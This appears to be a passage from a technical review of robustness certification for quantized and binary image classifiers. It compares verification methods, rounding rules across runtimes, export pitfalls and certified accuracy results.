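Networks without this preparation remain hard to verify. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) trained nine MNIST networks in the ordinary way, with pixels in steps of 1/255, and searched for the largest radius they could prove within an hour. They derive extra constraints one layer at a time, for example that two neurons can never both be on. For a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, they proved an average per-pixel radius of 0.032 over ten images, compared with 0.018 using the older formulation. Verifying Jia and Rinard's large network at a radius of 0.3 took only about four milliseconds of solving time. Jia and Rinard's training and coarser inputs probably explain most of this difference.

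Solvers have also become more trustworthy. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that writes out a proof, which a separate, formally verified program then checks. On a benchmark of 960 robustness questions, the solver proved robustness for all 125 robust inputs, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. They also found a bug in the solver that could have led to wrong deductions and that ordinary testing had trouble finding. They can also estimate how many adversarial inputs a network has, which is often more informative than knowing that at least one exists. They describe earlier solver-based methods as limited to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

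The field's annual competition now includes larger binary networks. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) proposed a set of traffic-sign classifiers that, according to the organizers, no tool from the 2022 competition could handle. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) adopted them with radii from 1 to 15, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes them among its benchmarks.

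*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) gives a fast exact test for a special case, in which the attacker covers part of the image with a patch of one colour. If the patch is grey and its position is fixed, each first-layer neuron switches at most once as the shade goes from black to white. A first layer with 100 neurons therefore has at most 101 possible outputs, and running the network once for each shows whether the patch can change the prediction.

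Other researchers are trying Ising machines, hardware that searches for low-energy states of many linked yes-or-no variables. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) translates the verification problem into such a search. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a machine on networks that distinguish only the digits 0 and 1, with accuracies of 16%, 70% and 56%. The machine finds attacks, but it cannot issue certificates because a failed search does not prove that no attack exists.

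*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact method that also covers activations with many steps. Its encoding needs 8 yes-or-no variables for an activation with 256 levels, instead of the usual 256. The full-size MNIST test used a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 32 neurons.

### What the device has to run

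| | IntRS | Binary network with a SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The vote does not change to another class, but the device may abstain | The network's class does not change |
| Allowed change | Euclidean length of the whole change | Change per pixel |
| Certainty | 99.9% for each image | A proof, if the solver is correct |
| Network runs per prediction | Hundreds to 100,000 | One |
| Time to certify a CIFAR-10 image | 56 s | Under 0.2 s |
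| Largest network tested | ResNet-50 | Four convolutional and three fully connected layers |

The 99.9% applies to each image separately, so certifying 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates. It also assumes fresh random noise. If a device reuses a stored set of noise patterns and an attacker knows them, the attacker can search for an image on which those patterns give the wrong vote.

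In return, smoothing needs no model of the network's arithmetic. The proof uses only the votes, so it covers requantization, saturation and any other chip-specific behavior, as long as the votes come from the same program that the device runs. A certificate computed on a workstation is not guaranteed to hold on a phone that rounds differently. A SAT proof depends on a written description of the network, which for a binary network is just a list of connections and a whole-number threshold for each neuron. The proof applies only if the device compares its counts with those same thresholds. If the device evaluates batch normalization in floating point instead, a sum very close to a threshold could land on the other side of it.

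## From the certified model to the program on the device

A verifier analyzes a description of a network rather than the compiled program that runs on the device. To produce that program, export tools rewrite the weights, merge layers and set rounding rules, and any of these steps can change an integer in the network. A certificate holds on the device only if the verifier analyzed the network after the last of these changes, or if its bounds account for them.

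### What export does to the layers

Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, including the CNN7 network that Xu and Singh trained for CACTUS. After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. The int8 operations that Google specifies for LiteRT, its runtime for phones and other small devices, don't include batch normalization, so exporters normally fold the two constants into the weights and bias of the previous layer.

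Suppose the neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.3 and bias 0.05 is followed by batch normalization that multiplies its sum by 2.4 and adds 0.1. Folding the normalization into the neuron gives weights 1.2 and −0.72 and bias 0.22. This is the same neuron in real arithmetic, but it may not be in integers. At a scale of 0.01, the original weights are exactly 50 and −30. An exporter that maps the folded weight 1.2 to 127 turns −0.72 into −76.2, which rounds to −76, so the ratio of the two weights moves from −0.6 to −0.598. A certificate for the first pair of integers does not cover the second. Training therefore has to fold before it rounds, and the verifier has to read the folded integers.

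Folding can also leave the channels of one layer with weights of very different sizes, which are hard to represent well with a shared scale. Google gives each output channel of a convolution its own scale, so every channel can use the full range from −127 to 127. Each channel then has its own requantization multiplier. The QA-IBP equations already allow a separate multiplier for every neuron, so this needs no new theory.

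In the last layer, QA-IBP tightens its bound on the margin by subtracting one class's row of integer weights from another's, which makes sense only if both rows have the same scale. If class A has a sum of 100 at scale 0.01 and class B has 60 at scale 0.02, the sums represent 1.0 and 1.2, so B has the higher score despite its smaller integer sum. Google also gives fully connected layers an 8-bit output, so the device compares rounded scores and two different sums can tie. A softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, rounds again, to multiples of 1/256.

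The outcome of a tie depends on the software. Arm's *TOSA Specification License* defines TOSA, a set of basic neural-network operations meant to give consistent results on many kinds of chips. Its operation for picking the class returns the lowest-numbered class in a tie, the same rule Lechner and colleagues assume.

Fusion merges several operations into one. A file in ONNX, a common exchange format for networks, can describe a quantized layer as a conversion to real numbers, an ordinary convolution, and a conversion back to integers. A runtime can carry out these steps in floating point or fuse them into a single integer operation, so the same file can lead to two different computations. AMD warns that ONNX Runtime will not convert AMD's custom quantization operator to an integer operation, and so will not run it any faster, which implies that the standard operator does get converted.

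Fusion can also remove a rounding step. Suppose two branches of a network each produce 2.5 and the next operation adds them. A fused operation can add first and return 5. Without fusion, each branch rounds before the addition, and the result is 6 if ties round up and 4 if they round to the nearest even integer.

Some layers may stay in floating point. For example, TensorFlow's *Quantization aware training comprehensive guide* shows how to quantize only a network's fully connected layers. The method of Lechner and colleagues also accepts networks that mix quantized and floating-point layers.

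### Pixels on their way to the network

A certificate covers a limited change in the integers that enter the first layer, but an attacker may change the image before the software converts it to those integers. The same limit applies to pixel levels if one integer step equals one level. If the exporter chose an input range a quarter wider than the images need, one step equals 1.25 levels. A change of 4 levels is then 3.2 steps, which rounding can turn into 4, so a certificate for 3 steps does not cover it. Converting both ends of the pixel interval in the same way as the image avoids the problem, because the conversion preserves order.

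Resizing is often harmless. Bilinear resizing replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either. Rounding the averages can still add one level to the change. If ties go to the even integer, 2.5 and 3.5 become 2 and 4, and a difference of one level becomes two. Lossy compression such as JPEG has no such simple limit, because it rounds values that each affect a whole block of pixels. An attack on the image before compression therefore needs its own analysis.

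### When 2.5 becomes 2, and when it becomes 3

Runtimes also disagree about how to round in requantization. ONNX's *QuantizeLinear* rounds to the nearest integer and resolves ties to the even one. TOSA's rescaling operation adds one half and rounds down, so ties go up. It also has an option called double rounding, for software that rescales in two stages. The table applies these rules, and the rounding down in the QA-IBP equations, to sums of 9, 10, 11 and 14 with a multiplier of 1/4:

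| Rule | Where it applies | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | QA-IBP equations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nearest, ties to even | ONNX | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Add half, then round down | TOSA, single rounding | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Round in two stages | TOSA, double rounding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Double rounding turns 9/4, or 2.25, into 3 because the first stage halves 9 to 4.5, which rounds to 5, and the second halves 5 to 2.5, which rounds to 3.

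One such difference can invalidate a certificate, even if the weights are the same. In the two-pixel network of the earlier sections, the neuron h has a multiplier of 1/4, and at radius 4 its lowest sum is 170, or 42.5 after scaling. Class A scores 2h + 5. Suppose class B has a constant score of 90. On a chip that rounds ties up, h is at least 43, so A scores at least 91 and the input is robust. On a chip that rounds ties to even, the pixel values 96 and 64 give h = 42, so A scores 89 and the chip outputs B.

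Arm's conversion code for TOSA turns a real scale into a shift and an integer multiplier, which is itself rounded. For a scale of 0.1, the exact multiplier would be 0.1 × 2³⁴ = 1,717,986,918.4, which is rounded down to the nearest integer. A sum of 25 should give 2.5 and round up to 3, but with the rounded multiplier it gives 2.4999999994 and rounds down to 2. Multipliers that are powers of two, which QA-IBP typically uses, are exact.

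In ONNX, the result can depend on the precision of the division. A scale of 0.1 stored as a 16-bit floating-point number is about 0.09998. Dividing 0.25 by it gives 2.5006 in 32-bit precision, which rounds to 3, and 2.5 in 16-bit precision, which rounds to 2. In the current version of the operation, the file can specify the precision; otherwise, the type of the scale determines it.

These rules change over time. PyTorch rounds ties to even, and Matthias, in *TOSA op with "round half to even" (lowering pytorch's quantize_per_tensor)*, looked for a way to reproduce this in TOSA. At the time, TOSA's reference program turned 2.5 into 3 when converting floating-point numbers to integers. The maintainers switched that conversion to ties-to-even in version 0.60, while integer rescaling kept the add-half rule. They also pointed out that a fixed rule for ties has limited benefit, because a small floating-point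 error can turn 3.49 into 3.51, which changes the rounded result from 3 to 4 under any tie rule.

Arm (2025) marked TOSA 1.0 as ready for release in May 2025. Two months earlier, *Add support for EXT-DOUBLEROUND and EXT-INEXACTROUND* (Chong, 2025) had proposed single, double and inexact rounding modes for a widely used compiler. Johnson's *RESCALE adding INEXACT_ROUND mode support and tests* describes how Arm tests inexact rounding. The reference program calculates the lowest and highest integers allowed, and a chip passes if its result is within that range. A compliant chip can therefore produce an integer that the verification did not account for.

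Interval bounds can account for these rounding differences if the verifier always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example at radius 4, h then lies between 42 and 53 instead of 42 and 52, and the certificate holds under all four rules in the table. Rounding this way adds at most one step to each neuron's interval, but the extra width can add up over many layers.

A chip that adds half a step when rounding can also reproduce QA-IBP's rounding exactly. With a multiplier of 1/64, the exporter subtracts 32 from every integer bias, which cancels the half step. This fails on a chip that rounds ties to even. A sum of 64 should give 1, but the correction reduces it to 32, and 32/64 is a tie that rounds to 0.

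### Why integer sums agree across hardware

A verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact real arithmetic and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed program. Szász and colleagues proved this for interval bounds and their more advanced variants. The main cause is that a floating-point sum depends on the order of its additions. In 32-bit precision, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while subtracting 2²⁴ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add in a different order on each run, so a single image can have several possible outputs.

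Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it gives more precise bounds on the ideal network but none on the deployed one. Interval bounds that account for rounding do cover the deployed program if the orders of addition that give the smallest and largest results are known. They usually aren't known when the network runs on unknown or changing hardware.

The practical effect seems to be small for ordinary networks. In three networks that run in 32-bit floating point, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, an attack search on the certified test images found none. But when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted up to 7.9% of the certificates, in a network that had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish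 such a network from an ordinary one.

Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius, and requires a margin large enough to cover that movement. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in 64-bit precision recovered most of the loss. ERAN, another verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when run in 32-bit precision. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof.

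Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another way to get certificates that hold in deployment. Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the sum as long as nothing overflows. This is the main advantage of integer networks for certification. Arm requires compliant chips to match the reference result exactly for integer operations, but allows an error for floating-point ones. In a draft of the rules, a sum of 784 products may be off by about 0.005% of the total magnitude of the products with 32-bit precision, and by up to 38% with 16-bit accumulation.

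Overflow removes this advantage. Under Arm's rules, the result is then "unpredictable", and a compliant chip may return any value. On real hardware, the result depends on how the register handles overflow. If an 8-bit register saturates, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, because the first sum stops at 127, whereas 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. A register that wraps around gives 100 in both cases, because the two wraps in the first calculation cancel. Its result is wrong only if the final sum does not fit in the register.

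Overflow is easy to rule out with a 32-bit register. The product of an unsigned 8-bit activation and a signed 8-bit weight has a magnitude of at most 255 × 128 = 32,640, so the sum of 65,793 such products stays below 2³¹. A 3 × 3 convolution would need more than 7,300 input channels to exceed that number of products.

### Integers simulated in floating point

Training software usually simulates integers with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A float32 number has 24 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not the next one. The largest possible product is 32,640, so a sum of up to 514 products always stays below this limit. A 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels sums 576 products, so even a modest layer can exceed the limit in the worst case.

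Interval bounds reach the limit of exact float32 arithmetic sooner because QA-IBP works with midpoints and radii, which may be half-integers, and float32 represents all multiples of 1/2 only up to 2²³. A sum of about 257 of the largest products reaches that value.

Errors beyond the limit rarely matter. In the QA-IBP network for MNIST, the multiplier is 1/64, so any sum above 2²⁴ saturates the output and an error of one has no effect. An error can change the output only if a partial sum passes the limit and later products bring it back into range. Certified training favours small weights, which makes this unlikely, but a proof still has to rule it out.

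In describing their algorithm, Lechner and colleagues do not specify the number format their verifier uses to sum the products. If it is float32, the bounds are exact only for neurons that stay within the limit, so anyone who relies on the certificates should check the format in the published code.

Every partial sum in a neuron's bounds is exact, in any order of addition, if 255 times the sum of the absolute values of its integer weights, plus the absolute value of its bias, is at most 2²³. If any neuron exceeds this limit, the verifier can use 64-bit floating point, which represents integers exactly up to 2⁵³, enough to sum about 276 billion of the largest products.

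### What each certificate covers

The table includes Murray's floating-point method for comparison. In training against a range of quantizations, δ is the largest rounding error allowed, and the guarantee covers accuracy on the given images, not accuracy under attack.

| Method | Weights | Activations | Rounding rule | Accumulator | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-IBP | 8-bit integers | 8-bit integers | Down | Exact sums, no overflow | Only if its integers match the model's |
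| CACTUS | Rounded to int8 | Not stated, probably real-valued | Nearest, for weights | Real arithmetic | No |
| Range of quantizations | Any within δ | Any within δ | Any with error up to δ | Real arithmetic | Only if all errors stay within δ and nothing saturates |
| IntRS | As on the device | As on the device | As on the device | As on the device | Yes, with 99.9% confidence, if this program cast the votes |
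| Binary network with SAT solver | −1, 0 or 1 | One bit | Whole-number thresholds | Exact counts | Only if it uses the same thresholds |
| Floating-point certificate | 32-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point | Nearest, ties to even | Floating point, overflow excluded | Only if it follows the IEEE floating-point standard |

Among the multi-bit methods that give proofs against attacks, QA-IBP comes closest to matching an integer device. The two differ in a short list of integers and rounding rules, all of which an engineer can inspect.

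### Closing the remaining gap

A bit-exact comparison runs the verifier's model and the device on the same inputs and compares the integers after every layer. Agreement on test images does not prove agreement everywhere, and Arm warns that a chip can pass its conformance tests without being compliant. For requantization, however, a complete test is feasible. An 8-bit output has 256 possible values and should never fall as the accumulated sum rises, so 255 thresholds describe the whole function. Testing the sums on either side of each threshold takes 510 runs per channel. If the device's rounding preserves order, matching results prove that it agrees with the model for every sum. Changing the bias of a single-neuron test layer can produce any sum.

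The comparison also has to include the final scores of the production build. Outputting the values between layers can stop the compiler from fusing those layers, and the engineer then tests a different program from the one that ships.

The verifier should work from the exported graph, the file that the device's compiler reads, which contains the folded weights, biases, scales and zero-points. Huang and colleagues come close to this with their exact verifier for networks quantized in PyTorch. Interval bounds are easy to adapt to the device's integer formula. If the formula preserves order, the verifier can apply it to both ends of every interval. Training does not have to use the same formula. A network trained with rounding down can still get valid certificates under the chip's rule, though perhaps fewer.

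The overflow check uses the same sum of absolute weights as the float32 check but compares it with 2³¹. Rescaling can impose a lower limit. In TOSA, for example, a multiplier of exactly 1 normally comes with a shift of 30, and rescaling then accepts only sums below 2²⁹ in absolute value.

Any later change to the weights, the scales, the compiler or the chip requires new certificates. LLVM's *Fix rescale with double rounding failing validation* followed a compiler update that added checks on rounding modes. After that update, one conversion path rejected networks with double rounding until developers declared support for it. Engineers could at least see that error, whereas a switch from double to single rounding could turn some 3s into 2s without any warning.

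Repeating the certification takes little compute for a network trained with QA-IBP, since one pass of bounds and a quick attack are enough to determine whether the network is robust on most images. Engineers can store a checksum of the compiled program with the certificates and check that it still matches before each release.

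## What certification costs in accuracy, training and scale

Papers on certified integer networks rarely test the same thing, so rows in the table are comparable only if they share a letter. Even those rows use networks that differ in size and design. Radii are per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale unless marked Euclidean.

| Method | Test and radius | Network | Bits | Clean | Certified | Guarantee | Group |
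|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved bit-vector method | MNIST, 4/255 | 106 computing neurons | 6 | 97.1% | 53% | Proof | A |
| QA-IBP, original | MNIST, 4/255 | 5 convolutional, 2 full layers | 8 | 99.2% | 95.6% | Proof | A |
| QA-IBP, reproduced | MNIST, 0.3 | CNN7 | 8 | 95.67% | 91.24% | Proof, activations unclear | B |
| CACTUS | MNIST, 0.3 | CNN7 | 8 | 96.07% | 92.01% | Proof, activations unclear | B |
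| Binary with SAT solver | MNIST, 0.3 | 4 convolutional, 3 full layers | 1 | 96.36% | 77.59% | Proof | B |
| QA-IBP, original | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 3 convolutional, 2 full layers | 8 | 39.6% | 34.1% | Proof | C |
| IntRS | CIFAR-10, 0.25 Euclidean | ResNet-20 | 8 | 80% | 61% | 99.9% confidence | C |
| QA-IBP, reproduced | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 8 | 64.47% | 56.90% | Proof, activations unclear | D |
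| CACTUS | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 8 | 71.24% | 58.33% | Proof, activations unclear | D |
| Binary with SAT solver | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4 convolutional, 3 full layers | 1 | 47.35% | 30.49% | Proof | D |
| QA-IBP, reproduced | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 8 | 32.57% | 20.75% | Proof, activations unclear | E |
| CACTUS | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 8 | 49.38% | 28.81% | Proof, activations unclear | E |
| Binary with SAT solver | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4 convolutional, 3 full layers | 1 | 35.00% | 22.55% | Proof | E |
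| CACTUS | TinyImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 30.78% | 17.34% | Proof, activations unclear | None |

The two rows in group C use different norms, but the Euclidean radius of IntRS covers every change that QA-IBP allows there. The IntRS guarantee is weaker, however. Training against a range of quantizations has no row because its guaranteed accuracy doesn't account for an attacker.

In group E, the one-bit network certified slightly more images than the 8-bit reproduction of QA-IBP. At this group's radius, the training recipe seems to matter more than the number of bits.

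### Accuracy lost before any rounding

Certified training lowers clean accuracy even in full-precision networks. The table lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent, as collected in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The figures for the four oldest ReLU methods come from Mao and colleagues' CTBench benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
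|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.67 / about 0 | 73.55 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
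| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

All of these methods except SortNet use ReLU networks. SortNet's layers limit how fast the output can change. It works unusually well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and poorly elsewhere. MTL-IBP adds the loss on a PGD attack to the IBP loss. TAPS trains the first part of the network with interval bounds and the rest with attacks, and STAPS does the same with SABR's smaller boxes.

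The two methods from 2026 copy from a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. AD-CERT's loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · IBP loss

where KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin, but here the best margin is finite. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by ln 8, about 2.1. This may help certification, since very large margins tend to require large weights, which widen the intervals.

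*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which instead matches the activations just before the last layer. CC-Dist usually keeps more clean accuracy, while AD-CERT certifies slightly more images. In the AD-CERT paper's comparison, which used the same teacher and settings for both methods, CC-Dist certified 59.80% of images at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT. De Palma's own six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, so most of that gap probably comes from the teacher or the tuning.

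AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points below at 8/255, and 6.7 points below on TinyImageNet. The gap from an ordinarily trained network is presumably larger, because the teacher's adversarial training already lowers accuracy somewhat. In return, almost all the robustness becomes provable. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network withstood a strong set of attacks on 36.69% of images, and the verifier certified 35.84%.

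The zeros for adversarial training are estimates from only ten images. On the first 500 images of each test set, De Palma certified similar networks on 1.2% of images at a radius of 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet at a radius of one pixel level. Adversarial training alone can therefore give a fair number of certificates at the smallest of these radii.

Progress has almost stopped at the larger radius, 8/255, where AD-CERT certifies only 0.56 points more than plain IBP, compared with 9.1 points more at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark, and also found little difference between old and new methods at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, their tuning improved both the standard and certified accuracy of MTL-IBP by about two points over earlier work, which may put its certified accuracy above AD-CERT's.

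All these accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on held-out training images instead, the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were always worse.

### The added cost of integers

The next table shows the percentage points lost to certified training and to int8 separately, first for clean accuracy and then for certified accuracy. Negative numbers are gains.

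| Change | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From adversarial training to AD-CERT, full precision | 9.5 / – | 19.9 / – | 0.6 / – |
| From full-precision SABR to CACTUS in int8 | 8.0 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 6.3 | 2.7 / 1.4 |
| From full-precision IBP to reproduced QA-IBP in int8 | 3.0 / −0.9 | 15.9 / 14.5 | 2.9 / 2.6 |
| From full-precision SABR to the same network rounded to int8 | 10.9 / 45.0 | 10.2 / 34.0 | 10.5 / 78.2 |

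Networks trained for integer quantization lose between 1 and 7 points of certified accuracy when quantized, according to CACTUS, which gives the more believable estimate. The loss may be larger, because CACTUS may not have rounded the activations. For IntRS, which runs the real integer program, int8 and full precision differed by at most five points.

Quantizing after training seems to lose far more accuracy in these experiments, though the losses in the last row probably reflect a poor conversion as well as rounding.

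The QA-IBP row is even harder to believe. At 2/255, the int8 network certified more images than a full-precision IBP network with the same basic architecture, which Mao and colleagues had tuned carefully. A better verifier can't explain this, because the IBP network's accuracy under attack was 56.10%, only 0.11 points above its certified accuracy. At 8/255, the reproduction fell 14.5 points short of IBP.

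### Two results for QA-IBP on CIFAR-10

Lechner and colleagues certified at most 34.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 1/255, and Xu and Singh certified 56.90% at twice that radius with their reproduction. The setups differed in almost every respect:

| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 3 convolutional and 2 full layers, about 1 million weights | 5 convolutional and 2 full layers, about 17 million weights |
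| Batch normalization | No | Yes |
| Radius used in training | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| Passes through the data | About 51,000 | 100 |
| Images per step | 512 | 32 |
| Weight decay | 0.00005 for the 34.1% result | 0.00001, the general setting |
| Verifier | Interval bounds, PGD and splitting | αβ-CROWN |

Part of the conflict comes from the training radius. The original network was trained for changes of up to 4/255 but tested at 1/255, and training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of full-precision IBP, for example, falls from 67.49% at 2/255 to 48.51% at 8/255. A network trained for 1/255 would probably have done better in the original experiments.

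A better verifier could have closed at most 5.5 points of the 22.8-point gap. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could have raised 34.1% only to 39.6%. Longer training doesn't explain the rest, since the original trained for about 500 times as many passes.

Lechner and colleagues lost all their certificates with larger networks, so a larger network alone should have made the results worse. They also lost them with a weight decay of 0.00001, apparently the value the reproduction used. Something in the reproduction must therefore have prevented the saturation that had stopped the gradients.

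Batch normalization is one possible explanation. Another, which seems likelier, is that the reproduction rounded only the weights, as the choice of αβ-CROWN suggests. Activations would then have no upper limit, so an upper bound could keep its gradient however far it rose. Xu and Singh don't give enough detail to confirm this explanation.

Unlike either candidate, the short warm-up might explain the poor result at 8/255. It lasted only about a third of one pass, while AD-CERT raises the radius over 120 passes at 8/255.

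A direct test would be to train CNN7 with rounded and clamped activations, once with batch normalization and once without, and count the saturated neurons. Until someone runs this test, 34.1% is the best CIFAR-10 result for QA-IBP that clearly applies to an integer network.

### Training and certification time

Xu and Singh trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using an A100 GPU. Training took 296 minutes with SABR, 312 with QA-IBP and 365 with CACTUS. QA-IBP and CACTUS, which account for quantization during training, therefore took about 5% and 23% longer than SABR.

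These differences in training time are hard to interpret. If ordinary training takes time T per batch, IBP takes about 2T, and SABR takes about (M + 2)T with an M-step attack. QA-IBP uses no attack, so without rounding it should take at most two-thirds of SABR's time. It took slightly longer than SABR, which suggests that simulated rounding is slow or that fixed overhead dominates when each batch has only 32 images.

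Implementation affects training time more than the choice between these methods does. AD-CERT took about 265 minutes to make 240 passes at the same radius, using a slice of an A100 and batches of 128. That is 1.1 minutes per pass, compared with 3.0 for SABR in the other experiment.

The original QA-IBP training made about 42,700 passes through MNIST, compared with 70 for AD-CERT. It processed 2.56 billion images, 512 times as many as the CIFAR-10 reproduction. Lechner and colleagues don't report how long this took. A rough count of the multiplications suggests between two and twelve days on a GPU that sustains ten trillion operations per second, depending on how the layers pad their inputs. The reproduction is some evidence that far fewer passes would be enough.

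Certification can take longer than training. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took 7.4 hours and certifying the test set took three days, or about 26 seconds per image. At 8/255, training took 4.4 hours and certification took 9.9 hours. Certification probably takes longer at 2/255 because α, the weight on the interval bounds, is only 0.01, compared with 0.5 at 8/255. With a weight that low, proving the network's robustness requires αβ-CROWN.

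Much of this verification time may be unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and the best trade-offs stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Certified networks below 8 bits

Solver-based methods have verified small networks with as few as 4 bits, but those networks were not trained for robustness. Jia and Rinard trained one-bit networks. No one appears to have published certified training results for 2 to 7 bits.

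QA-IBP's equations work at any bit width, but fewer bits make saturation harder to avoid. The CIFAR-10 network of Lechner and colleagues stores activations in steps of 1/16, up to almost 16. A 4-bit format with about the same range has steps of 1. An interval from 3.9 to 4.2 becomes 3 to 4, more than three times as wide, while one from 4.2 to 4.5 shrinks to the single value 4. Smaller steps would reduce this effect but also lower the maximum, so more bounds would saturate. These jumps in interval width would probably also make training less stable, since a small change in a weight can turn a single value into an interval or an interval into a single value.

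### How far this is from a driving system

The int8 ResNet-18 that Xu and Singh certified on TinyImageNet is the most demanding quantized network with worst-case certificates. CNN7 has more weights, but most of them are in a single layer and its images are smaller. IntRS has handled the larger ResNet-50, with a statistical guarantee. For comparison, BEVFormer is a research network from 2022 that finds vehicles and pedestrians in camera images:

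| | Certified int8 ResNet-18 | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One image of 64 × 64 pixels | Six images of 1600 × 900 pixels |
| Input values | 12,288 | 25.9 million |
| Parameters | About 11 million | About 69 million |
| Output | One of 200 classes | A list of objects with position, size, direction and speed |

The parameter counts differ by a factor of six, but the inputs differ by a factor of 2,100. Robustness is also harder to specify for a detector than for a classifier. A classifier is robust if the same class keeps the highest score, while a detector has to keep finding the same objects in nearly the same places, so someone has to decide how much movement is acceptable.

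Most of this gap would remain for a driving network even if int8 quantization had no drawbacks, because certified training is also limited at full precision. The largest benchmark in De Palma's full-precision experiments is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. On it, CC-Dist certified 14.12% of images at a radius of one pixel level, with 28.62% clean accuracy.

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the layers, but it needs too much noise for an input this large. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing each of 25.9 million values by one level gives a Euclidean change of about 20. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8 times the noise scale, so covering that change would take a noise scale above 5, which would make the image unrecognizable.

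Quantization adds two obstacles: saturation during training and weaker verifiers. The best full-precision results at small radii depend on a strong verifier for ReLU networks, and no comparable verifier exists for int8 networks of that size. Training an integer network with AD-CERT's loss could therefore make it robust without any current tool being able to prove it.
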